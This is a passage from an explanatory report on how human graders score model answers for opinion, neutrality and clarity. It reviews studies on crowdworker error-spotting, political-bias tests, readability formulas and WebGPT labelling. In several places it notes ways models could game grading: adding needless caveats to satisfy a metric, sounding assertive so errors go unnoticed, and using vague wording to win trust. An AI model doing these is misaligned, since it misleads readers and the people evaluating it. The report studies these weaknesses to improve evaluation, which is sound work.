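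Leaving out the opinion is safest for the writer, but a person who asks for a description of a city may well want to know whether it is worth seeing. It might be better to replace sentence 7 with the facts behind the opinion, such as the hills above a wide river, the tiled house fronts and the viewpoints over the old districts. A grader can check these, and readers can decide for themselves whether they find such a place beautiful. Similarly, sentence 6 could give rents and resident numbers instead of "ruined". But this takes more words and knowledge, and a scoring rule that only penalises opinions doesn't reward a model for including these facts.

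### Assertive wording and missed errors

A rule about wording only works if labellers notice wording and can judge it separately from content, which Hosking and colleagues found they often can't do.

In the first experiment, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by models, for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors did.

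In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, this time with instructions to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of the responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses each group marked as containing a factual error.

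| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive responses, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at only about a tenth of it in assertive ones.

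Cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains some of the difference in the researchers' ratings. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they say their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Neither point explains why crowdworkers reported fewer errors where the researchers found more.

The experiment tested factual errors, so it doesn't directly show how labellers treat "It is the most beautiful capital in Europe", but it makes it likely that a flat tone helps such a sentence. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since better responses may simply sound more assertive. They found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. Because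 the models also differed in other ways, they treat this as only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness.

Two smaller results bear on how to write rules for labellers. First, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts hadn't changed. Poor marks on one criterion seem to lower marks on others, so a labeller who dislikes the gushing tone of sentence 7 may mark sentence 4 more harshly. Second, people who had just checked for the listed errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely. Adding "opinion stated as fact" to a checklist would therefore probably lower the overall rating of opinionated answers, even without instructions on how much it should matter.

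### Why people reject an answer

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to capture the reasons for people's preferences, which pairwise comparisons leave out. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on topics where people's values differ. They ranked four answers to each prompt, rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own criteria. The cleaned data cover 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. OpenAI, which ran the study, generated three of the four answers to reflect different opinions on how best to respond, so the data contain more opinionated answers than a chatbot would normally give.

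One prompt was "Should people stop eating beef in the world". Answer A listed environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and left the decision to the reader. Answer B said that eating beef is "a personal right" and that a world of imposed diets would be undesirable. Answer C defended beef as cultural heritage, and answer D said people should definitely stop because cows are sentient. Nine of the 14 people who judged these answers called D unacceptable, and four called C unacceptable. Their reasons included that D imposes an opinion and leaves people no choice, and that an AI shouldn't tell anyone what to do.

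Answer B also states an opinion as fact, since it ranks personal freedom above environmental and ethical concerns without saying whose ranking that is. Only one person called it unacceptable, and that person rejected all four answers. Five people ranked it first, and some described it as fair or objective. A few people noticed the opinion, including one who called the answer libertarian and ranked it last. But people seem much better at spotting an opinion that tells them what to do than one that tells them they are free to choose. A reward model trained on these rankings would learn to penalize opinions like D's but would get little signal to penalize opinions like B's.

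Individual graders can also be inconsistent. On the question of whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens, one participant marked a free-market answer as unacceptable because it took a particular perspective, and then ranked it first.

The criteria that people wrote often conflict. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the list includes these:

- The answer should give arguments for and against, so that users can reach their own conclusion.
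- It should take a clear, one-sided stance (rated negatively on average).
- It should stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence either way.

When a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without being sued, people on average wanted the answer to have both "a clear moral objection" to discrimination and a neutral, non-judgemental tone. But only the person who wrote an extra criterion rated it, so a positive average may reflect only one person's rating.

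Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of each list, with up to four criteria that don't conflict. In the hiring example, the shorter version leaves out both the moral objection and the neutral tone. The remaining criteria include a warning about legal risks and an instruction to challenge sexist stereotypes. Removing the conflicts makes the rubric usable, but a grader who sees only the short list wouldn't know people disagreed.

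To test the rubrics, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer with the higher rubric score won a little over 60% of the individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The rubrics clearly capture part of what people want, and much of what they miss may be disagreement between people, which no shared rubric could reflect.

### Contested political questions

Developers have written their most detailed rules on opinion for political topics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The five range from a charged liberal wording, through a neutral one, to a charged conservative one. A model grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias:

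- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue on which several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The third of these comes closest to opinion stated as fact. OpenAI wants models to present political opinions as views that other people hold, as Wikipedia does. When bias did appear, its three most common forms were political opinions presented as the model's own, one-sided coverage and amplified slant.

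Bias scores were low overall. The two older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o) at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI's own examples of good behaviour didn't score zero. Either the examples contain some bias or the grader penalises some acceptable answers, so small differences near the bottom of the scale don't mean much.

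OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show political bias. Most responses in ordinary use have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased.

The test questions were in US English, but OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias apply in other regions. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that cultures differ over what counts as an inappropriate opinion. The same five headings could well apply everywhere, but graders in different countries might disagree about which sentences belong under them.

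Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. It uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported (even-handedness), whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the model refuses.

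| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

The two columns measure different things. A model could get full marks for even-handedness by writing two equally confident and one-sided essays, without marking any opinion as an opinion. For example, "Lisbon is the most beautiful capital in Europe" and "Lisbon is the ugliest capital in Europe" would be an even-handed pair if the model wrote them for two people who had asked for opposite cases. Scoring pairs for even-handedness makes sense when users request an argument, but it tells us little about how a model handles "Describe Lisbon", where nobody has asked it to take a side.

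The comparison between companies isn't quite equal because the Claude models ran with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's even-handedness verdicts 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. Some of the two models' disagreements involved vague attribution. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response noted, without any detail, that the issue is complex and that people have different perspectives. Claude failed such pairs for lack of substance. Even with the same rubric, then, graders can disagree about whether a statement like "many people disagree about this" is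 substantial enough.

Scores have since risen. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Its September system card describes Opus 5.5 as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for this result. It ran its own test of 36 pairs on Sonnet and Haiku, and a judge from another company rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. That is compatible with 99%, but with so few pairs even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

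A model can also favour a side without stating any opinion. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) asked 160 ChatGPT users in five US states to put the same election questions to their own accounts, with memory of past conversations on and off. Two model judges rated the slant of each answer without being told which setting had produced it. In the preliminary results, answers given with memory on moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. A rule against stating opinions as facts would not catch this, because each sentence could be true and properly attributed.

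What counts as "neutral" depends on the comparison. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. An earlier Grok model had scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. Grok may have changed between the two tests, but one model could also produce both results, because the Swedish study measured which side a text takes and Anthropic's test measured whether opposite requests get equal help. The middle of Swedish politics also differs from the middle of American politics, and the evidence doesn't necessarily support either position.

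### Where neutral wording misleads

"Some people date the Lisbon earthquake to 1755 and others to 1775" presents a settled date as a dispute. A claim-by-claim check might well pass it, since the Lisbon answer gives the second date and the sentence is therefore true. The same wording does more harm in "Some people think vaccines cause autism and others disagree". Large studies have found no link, but a parent may act on the impression that experts are divided. A rule that rewards balance can therefore make an answer less accurate without adding a false sentence.

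OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are multiple "legitimate" viewpoints. Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and it also asks for factual accuracy. These conditions are sensible, but the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate and when a consensus exists. Anthropic's measure of opposing views also relies partly on words like "however" and "although", so a model trained to do well on it could learn to add caveats to claims that don't need them.

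The main reply in favour of neutral wording is that people are bad at judging when evidence is overwhelming, especially when it supports their own side. Mettler and Mondak found in a survey that education and knowledge reduced guessing but had little effect on partisan error. If graders let a model state a view as fact whenever they find the evidence strong enough, the model will learn their politics along with their knowledge and repeat both to a very large number of readers. An overly balanced answer at least mentions the view that turns out to be right.

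Readers may also prefer neutral wording. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some popular models, and that a small change to the prompt can produce more neutral answers that more users trust. That gives companies a good reason to want neutral wording, but users' trust is weak evidence of accuracy, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers put the most trust in the responses with the most errors.

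Much of this conflict goes away if graders apply neutrality to individual claims rather than whole answers. The effect of a basic-income trial on employment is a factual matter, so an answer should state it as plainly as the data allow. Whether the benefits are worth the cost depends on values, so the answer should explain who holds each view and why. For Alfama, the answer can state the change in rents as fact and attribute the word "ruined" to the people who use it.

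That leaves questions where experts disagree about the evidence itself, such as how a high minimum wage affects employment. Evans and colleagues would accept a view on this if it came with a note about the disagreement, but "economists disagree" could describe an even split or a few dissenters. To score such a note, a grader has to know how the experts divide, which a rule about wording cannot supply.

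## Scoring clarity

Clarity needs its own score because an answer can get its facts right and attribute its opinions properly but still be hard to follow, and a clear answer can be wrong. Sentence 3 of the Lisbon answer ("An earthquake destroyed most of the city in 1775") is clear, but its date is wrong. The error does harm partly because most readers will understand the sentence at once and believe it. Clarity is also at least as hard to define as accuracy.

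### Clear to whom

"Pombal's engineers rebuilt the Baixa on a grid" is clear to an architectural historian. A first-time visitor to Lisbon may not know that Pombal was the minister who took charge after the earthquake, or that the Baixa is the low-lying centre of the city. Clarity therefore depends on the reader as well as the text.

Published definitions don't quite settle whether clarity depends on the reader or only on the text. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) defines clarity as the degree to which the meaning of a text "is absorbed without effort". That definition involves a reader, but the paper classifies clarity among the qualities that a grader judges by looking only at the text.

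People seem to have a reader in mind when they judge clarity. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) studied the reasons people gave for placing 90 GPT-4 explanations at elementary, high school or graduate level. People mentioned vocabulary most often, but they also cited where a topic appears in the curriculum to justify the two higher levels, and helpful examples and analogies to justify the elementary level.

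Belem and colleagues also compared two small rating models with human judgements on five sets of texts. The first rates readability, including coherence, vocabulary and sentence structure, and its correlation with the human judgements never exceeded 0.17. The second rates how much expertise a text demands, and its correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. The first model's correlations were probably low because nearly all the texts were grammatical and coherent, so it put most of them in the same class.

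A clarity score means little unless the grading instructions specify a reader. It's unclear from the prompt "Describe Lisbon" who is asking, so whoever writes the instructions has to choose a reader, such as an adult who has never been to Portugal. Choosing a different reader could change which of two answers scores higher.

### Fluency, coherence, brevity and simplicity

Graders easily confuse clarity with other qualities of good writing. The table rewrites sentence 3 to separate them.

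| Quality | Rewritten sentence | How it differs from clarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency: the text flows well | "Earthquake destroy most of city in 1775." | It isn't fluent, but everyone understands it. |
| Coherence: the ideas connect logically | "An earthquake destroyed most of the city in 1775, so it is the capital of Portugal." | Both halves are clear, but the "so" makes no sense. |
| Brevity: there are no unnecessary words | "In 1775, most of it went." | It is short, but a reader can't tell what went or why. |
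| Simplicity: the words and grammar are plain | "The ground shook, and then most of it was not there." | The words are simple, but "it" could be the ground or the city. |

Researchers have often failed to keep clarity separate from other qualities. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 on human evaluation of computer-generated text. The papers used 204 names for the qualities they measured, which the reviewers reduced to 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings and "readability" had 10. "Clarity" had only four, but one of them was whether the text was correct given the system's input, so at least one published clarity score measured accuracy. Just over half of the papers defined none of their qualities. The count of 71 is also uncertain, because when nine of the reviewers worked alone in a trial, they agreed little about which quality a paper had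 measured (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12).

One remedy is to split clarity into parts and define each one. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues did this at the Fraunhofer institute in Germany, dividing comprehensibility into fluency, non-redundancy, understandability and readability. Four models answered a question about why the institute runs listening tests, and the researchers kept each model's best and worst answer. Twenty people judged the eight texts. Five gave scores from 1 to 5, five said whether each text met each criterion, five compared texts in pairs, and five picked the best and worst text in groups of four.

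The separate scores were sometimes informative. One bad answer, which was just the letters A to E on separate lines, averaged 2.6 for readability but 1.0 for understandability. This makes sense because the letters are easy to read but meaningless. A wordy answer from GPT-4 scored 3.0 for non-redundancy but 4.8 for overall comprehensibility, so its padding doesn't seem to have made it harder to understand. But participants complained that the criteria overlapped. Even with written definitions, they struggled to tell readability from fluency, or understandability from comprehensibility.

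The study's agreement figures compare the four methods rather than individual people. Most pairs of methods ranked the eight texts similarly, with correlations above 0.5. The exception was picking the best and worst of four texts, which agreed less with the other methods on comprehensibility. That method ranked one short answer fifth, while the other three ranked it first. This might be because people using it judged comprehensibility as a whole rather than by its four parts. It could also be chance, since only five people used each method.

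### Readability formulas

The cheapest way to measure clarity is to count words and syllables. Rudolf Flesch's Reading Ease formula, published in 1948, is still widely used:

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and a higher score means easier reading. "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" has 6 words and 11 syllables, so it scores

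$$206.835 - 1.015 \times 6 - 84.6 \times \frac{11}{6} = 45.6$$

A score of 80 or more is usually considered suitable for sixth-graders, according to *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*. By that standard, the plain sentence about Lisbon is far too hard for them, mainly because "capital" and "Portugal" have three syllables each. "The ground shook, and then most of it was not there" scores 111, above the usual top of the scale, because every word has one syllable. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "Portugal the of capital is Lisbon" also scores 45.6.

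Flesch meant the formula for longer passages, where such oddities partly average out, but it doesn't do well there either. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight formulas with readers' ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. Reading Ease correlated with the ratings at 0.29. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which converts the same two ratios into a US school grade, correlated at only 0.16, although it is the most popular formula in research on plain-language summaries.

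One of the summaries describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers gave the summary 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but most of the formulas placed it at college level or above. The summary explains that the syndrome is "a very serious lung disease". A formula counts the syllables in the long name but can't detect that an explanation follows.

All five language models that Cachola and colleagues tried beat every readability formula, and the best reached 0.56. They prompted it to assume an adult reader and not to use readability formulas. They tried three prompts and reported the best one, which inflates the models' scores a little, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

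Readability formulas may be better at recovering the level a writer aimed for than at predicting how easy readers find the text. Belem and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between Reading Ease and the complexity level a science writer had intended. In the other paper, the rank correlation between Reading Ease and readers' own ratings was 0.15. Both papers used science summaries from the same earlier project, though not exactly the same ones.

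Readability formulas remain popular because they are free and need no readers. The pediatric anaesthesia study used six of them to estimate how well lay people would understand model-written advice to parents, without testing the advice on any lay readers.

### Ratings by readers

Researchers can also ask people to rate a text's clarity, but the raters don't agree very well. In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models*, ten readers rated consent forms and model-written revisions of them for clarity and five other qualities. GPT-5's revisions averaged 3.78 for clarity, and the originals averaged 2.98. The ratings had a reliability of 0.59 out of 1, which the study calls "fair".

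That figure describes the average of all ten readers. If the average of $k$ readers has reliability $r_k$, a standard formula gives the reliability of one reader:

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k} = \frac{0.59}{10 - 9 \times 0.59} = 0.13$$

One person's rating would therefore be a very poor guide to what other readers think. For a developer who collects a single rating for each answer, the relevant figure may be closer to 0.13 than to 0.59.

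Many studies don't report how well their raters agreed. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found no agreement figure in 27 of them. Only two reported low agreement, and the survey suggests that studies with poor agreement may have left the figure out. Evaluations of clarity could easily have the same problem.

Ratings also measure how well people feel they have understood. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,000 people in total. Participants read about a software treatment for insomnia or nicotine dependence, either in the manufacturer's words or in a version simplified by GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 4, perceived understanding of the insomnia treatment rose from 1.29 to 1.61 with the simplified text and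 from 1.34 to 1.38 with the original. Participants also rated the simplified text clearer, but the experiments did not test what they had understood. The simplified version also had better paragraphing and emphasised key points, while the original was plain text, so layout may explain part of the gain.

### Comprehension tests

In a comprehension test, readers answer questions about what they have just read. A question about the Lisbon answer might be "According to the text, when did the earthquake happen?" The correct answer is 1775 because that is the date in the text. The test measures whether readers understood the text, even if what it says is false. Such a test comes closest to what a clarity score should capture, because readers can wrongly believe they understood a text, and neither a formula nor a rating would show it.

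Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, used all three kinds of measure on the same texts. They took 50 medical abstracts with plain-language summaries written by people, and had a model write six more summaries of each abstract. In total, 150 people without medical training rated the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions about them. The measures gave three different results:

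- Three readability formulas favoured the model's summaries.
- Readers' ratings showed almost no difference.
- Readers answered more questions correctly after reading the human summaries.

The formulas' scores also did not differ significantly between the human summaries and the scientific abstracts they were meant to simplify. When the researchers asked the model to prioritize simplicity, the resulting summaries got the lowest simplicity ratings.

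The human summaries were the shortest, which may have made answers easier to find. The readers also weren't always careful. When Guo and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check, along with unusually fast and slow responses, only 34% of the responses remained. The comparison above uses the full set. In the filtered set, higher ratings did go with better test results, but a rating one standard deviation higher went with a normalised test score only 0.04 to 0.05 higher.

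A newer study, *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that 50 lay readers understood health summaries that GPT-5.2 had personalised for them better than expert-written ones. Each person read three expert-written summaries and then three personalised ones, so practice could have helped with the later ones. Before reading each personalised summary, they had also asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, so they may have learned some of the answers from the chat.

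The same study shows why such tests are rare. Readers took 88 minutes each on average, or roughly 73 hours in total for 300 readings. The scores also depend on human judgement, because experts choose the questions. GPT-4o drafted ten questions for each of 119 abstracts, and three medical experts chose four of the ten. On the abstracts that all three handled, their choices overlapped by only 41%, compared with about 27% for random picks. Other tests cover very few texts. In *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, 99 people answered eight factual questions about each document they read, but there were only four documents.

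Comprehension tests are also hard to use in pairwise comparison. Someone who has read one description of Lisbon already knows some of what the second one says, so each description needs separate readers. The two groups also need to know equally little about Lisbon beforehand, since many people could name its country without reading anything.

Comprehension questions are harder to use for scoring clarity when the prompt is open-ended. Summaries of one medical abstract should all contain its main result, so readers of every summary can be asked the same questions. Descriptions of Lisbon may have too little in common for that. If each description gets its own questions, one may score lower only because its questions were harder.

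### Fluent text and judged accuracy

Psychologists have found that people are somewhat more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to process. If graders do the same, they will overrate the accuracy of fluent answers. There is little direct evidence on model-written answers, though crowdworkers miss more errors when the wording is assertive.

The studies above offer some indirect evidence. When GPT-5 rewrote the consent forms, readers' ratings for clarity rose, and their ratings for trustworthiness rose from 3.30 to 3.72. In the study by Guo and colleagues, test results were best predicted by ratings of faithfulness, meaning how accurate readers thought a summary was. Accurate summaries may be easier to understand, or people who understood a summary may have rated it as more accurate. The differences between the ratings were too small to conclude much about which matters most.

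Checking claims before rating clarity, or having different people do the two jobs, can reduce the problem. Neither helps if a grader then combines the results into one overall preference.

### Simplifications that change the facts

Simplifying "About three million people live in the Lisbon metropolitan area" to "About three million people live in the city" raises the Flesch readability score from 27 to 72, so a writer who aims only for readability would make the change. But the original sentence is roughly true, and the simpler one is false for anyone who takes "the city" to mean the municipality.

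Simplifying can also add errors, because explaining a term often means adding information that wasn't in the source. *FactPICO* (2024) found a clear trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy in model-written summaries of medical evidence. GPT-4 and Llama 2 added more false information than Alpaca, a weaker model whose summaries were less simple. These models are old, but Chan and colleagues found in 2026 that personalising summaries could still increase the risk of invented content. But leaving explanations out isn't a good solution, since readers who thought a summary gave them the background they needed also tended to do better on Guo and colleagues' test.

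Expert review can catch such errors. Three psychiatrists checked the simplified texts about insomnia and nicotine dependence before anyone else read them. *Translating Legalese* (2023) tested simple summaries of US Supreme Court opinions on ordinary readers, after a trained legal professional had read every generated summary. The paper still describes a trade-off between exactness and accessibility as inherent. The same trade-off applies to a description of Lisbon, where every qualification about boundaries and dates makes the text more exact and a little harder to read.

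### Vague text is hard to fault

A writer can also avoid errors by saying less. Do and Geyer (2025) tested this in *Hide or Highlight* with 148 employees of their company, IBM. Participants imagined they were journalists and read biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. The first group saw the original text. The second saw a version with vague details in place of the false ones, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". The third saw a mark in place of each false detail. The last two groups saw the original text, one with the false parts highlighted and the other with the correct parts highlighted.

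| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Original | Vague wording | Details removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the system | 3.22 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Correctness | 3.15 | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.43 | 3.07 |
| Coherence | 3.97 | 4.00 | 3.70 |

Vague wording significantly increased participants' trust and their ratings of correctness compared with the original wording. The strategies made no significant difference to ratings of completeness, coherence, relevance or conciseness.

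The vague versions deserved their higher correctness ratings because they contained fewer errors. The researchers knew from earlier human checks which details were false, and they corrected the rewritten text by hand. A model that has to guess which of its claims are wrong would also make some true ones vague, and the study doesn't show how readers would react to that.

The completeness ratings are more worrying for anyone designing a score. The vague text had lost many specific details, but its readers rated it about as complete as the original. Do and Geyer suggest that this is because almost none of the readers had heard of the people in the biographies. A grader who doesn't know what is missing can't easily take points off for it. However, with about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small drop in the ratings.

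The same approach would work on the Lisbon answer. "Lisbon is a major city. Many people live there. An earthquake once did great damage. The city has a long history." Every claim is true, so precision rises from 75% to 100%, and no reader would find the text hard to follow. A comprehension test that asked for the year of the earthquake would expose the missing detail, because readers couldn't answer. A rubric could do the same with less work by scoring specificity separately, as Howcroft and colleagues do by listing "vague/specific" as its own property.

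Such a rubric shouldn't penalize all vagueness. If a model can't give the correct year of the earthquake, "in the eighteenth century" is better than a wrong answer like "in 1775", because it is true and still gives a rough date. The rubric should penalize "once", which gives almost no information about the date.

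## What human grading costs and how far graders agree

A grader has to read an answer carefully to notice that "once" is too vague a date for an earthquake, or that 1775 is the wrong year. For OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 model that is now long out of date, Nakano and colleagues recorded the steps of this careful reading, how long each comparison took, and how often two labellers reached the same verdict.

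### Ten minutes per comparison

WebGPT's full procedure for comparing two answers had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its sources.
3. Rate how far to trust each source that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for support and relevance.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
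7. Decide which answer is more useful overall.

The last step offered five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle.

Labellers worked from the cited passages because Nakano and colleagues thought independent research would be difficult and subjective. To check sentence 3 of the Lisbon answer without a source, a labeller has to search for the earthquake, choose a page to trust and decide what counts as "most of the city". If the labeller has a passage that dates the earthquake to 1755, the mismatch is visible in seconds. Two labellers who read the same passage are also more likely to agree than two who search separately, but they will both accept an error in the source.

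Even with this shortcut, a comparison took about 10 minutes on average. The project collected 21,548 comparisons, which took about 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. People also spent about 1,550 hours browsing the web and writing example answers for the model to imitate.

Most of the 56 contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. They completed a paid trial and OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. Five of them supplied about half of the data. If that also holds for the comparisons alone, each of the five spent around 360 hours on them, and the reward model learned largely from their judgement.

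Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, if a tie against a preference counts as half an agreement. On that measure, two labellers who chose at random but used each verdict as often as one another would agree at least 50% of the time, so 73% corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.46. The two judges in Kamalloo and colleagues' study of short factual answers reached a kappa of 0.73.

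Labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as with each other, so the disagreement probably comes more from the task than from careless labelling. If carelessness had caused most of it, two labellers should have agreed less often than a labeller and a researcher, because either labeller could have made a mistake. Researchers can be careless too, though, which weakens this inference.

### What the reward model saw

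Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final verdict, and they merged "much better" with "better". They also tried training it to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on WebGPT, called this a frustrating finding in an interview with the reinforcement learning podcast Talk RL. Labellers go through a long process, which he thought might take half an hour, and then "you only use one bit of information". The paper's average of 10 minutes is probably more accurate than his estimate. With ties there are three possible verdicts, so each carries slightly more than one bit. All 21,548 verdicts would fit into about four kilobytes, less than two pages of text.

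Schulman thought it should be possible to do better but said the simple method had been hard to beat, in this project and in others. One possible reason is that the extra ratings were incomplete. For most of the project, labellers had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons and could skip everything but the final verdict in the rest.

Suppose the Lisbon answer loses to another description because its year is wrong. The labeller may have marked that claim as unsupported, but the reward model is trained only on which answer won. It can learn that wrong dates are bad only from thousands of other comparisons. If answers with wrong dates also tend to contain more superlatives, it may learn to penalise superlatives instead.

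### Graders who don't know the subject

Giving labellers sources was partly a response to a problem that Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) reported in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. Their volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, compared paragraph-length answers to questions about history, politics, biology and other subjects. They could use Wikipedia, but said in interviews that they often didn't know the topics and found it hard to tell whether an answer was correct. They spent about two minutes on each pair, and had particular trouble with answers that were partly right and then contradicted themselves.

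This makes one of the paper's main results harder to interpret. The system under test looked up documents before writing an answer. Krishna and colleagues secretly replaced those documents with random Wikipedia paragraphs and asked the volunteers to compare the two sets of answers. With one setting, answers based on the right documents got 40% of the votes and answers based on random ones got 33%, with 27% ties. With another setting, the answers based on random documents got slightly more votes. They conclude that the system didn't use the documents it looked up. Word counts support this conclusion, since both sets of answers shared about as many words with the relevant documents. But the votes alone would look much the same if one set had been more accurate and the volunteers couldn't tell.

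The volunteers could spot large differences between answers. In the first setting, they preferred the human-written answer 68% of the time and the system's only 14% of the time, often because the system's answer went off topic. They didn't need to know the topic to notice that, as they would to notice a wrong year.

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 people with degrees in the subjects they judged. The experts compared answers in seven fields, wrote a paragraph to justify each choice, and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes per question. The 260 judgements cost $845, or $3.25 each, which works out to between $6.50 and $13 an hour. Experts paid normal professional rates would cost far more.

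Xu and colleagues then read 50 of these justifications and 50 that WebGPT's labellers had written.

- Experts mentioned factuality 36 times, and WebGPT's labellers 20 times.
- Experts gave completeness as a deciding reason 12 times, and the labellers 6 times.
- Both groups gave ease of understanding as a deciding reason equally often, and more often than anything else.
- The labellers were much more likely to decide on conciseness or on how specific an answer was.

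One expert, for example, rejected an answer about blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break clots up, which they don't. Another preferred an answer that gave two causes of baldness over one that gave a single theory, but added that both had left out genetics. Few people without training would have noticed that omission, since nothing in either answer is wrong.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the labellers. The two groups judged different questions and answers from different models, and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, which left more room to mention factuality. But length can't fully explain the difference, because the labellers wrote less and still mentioned conciseness and specificity more. People probably judge the qualities they are able to judge. This is reassuring for clarity, because experts and non-experts care about it equally, and a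 non-expert may even be the better judge of whether an ordinary reader can follow the text.

Experts didn't reach consensus either. Kappa between experts was 0.40 in economics, about 0.5 in biology and physics, and 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as a failure by the experts. Two experts can agree that one answer is more complete but harder to follow than the other, and still choose differently.

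Grading answers to "Describe Lisbon" would require several experts for each comparison, since no single expert covers the earthquake, the population and Alfama's housing. Someone would still have to combine their verdicts.

### Professionals as graders

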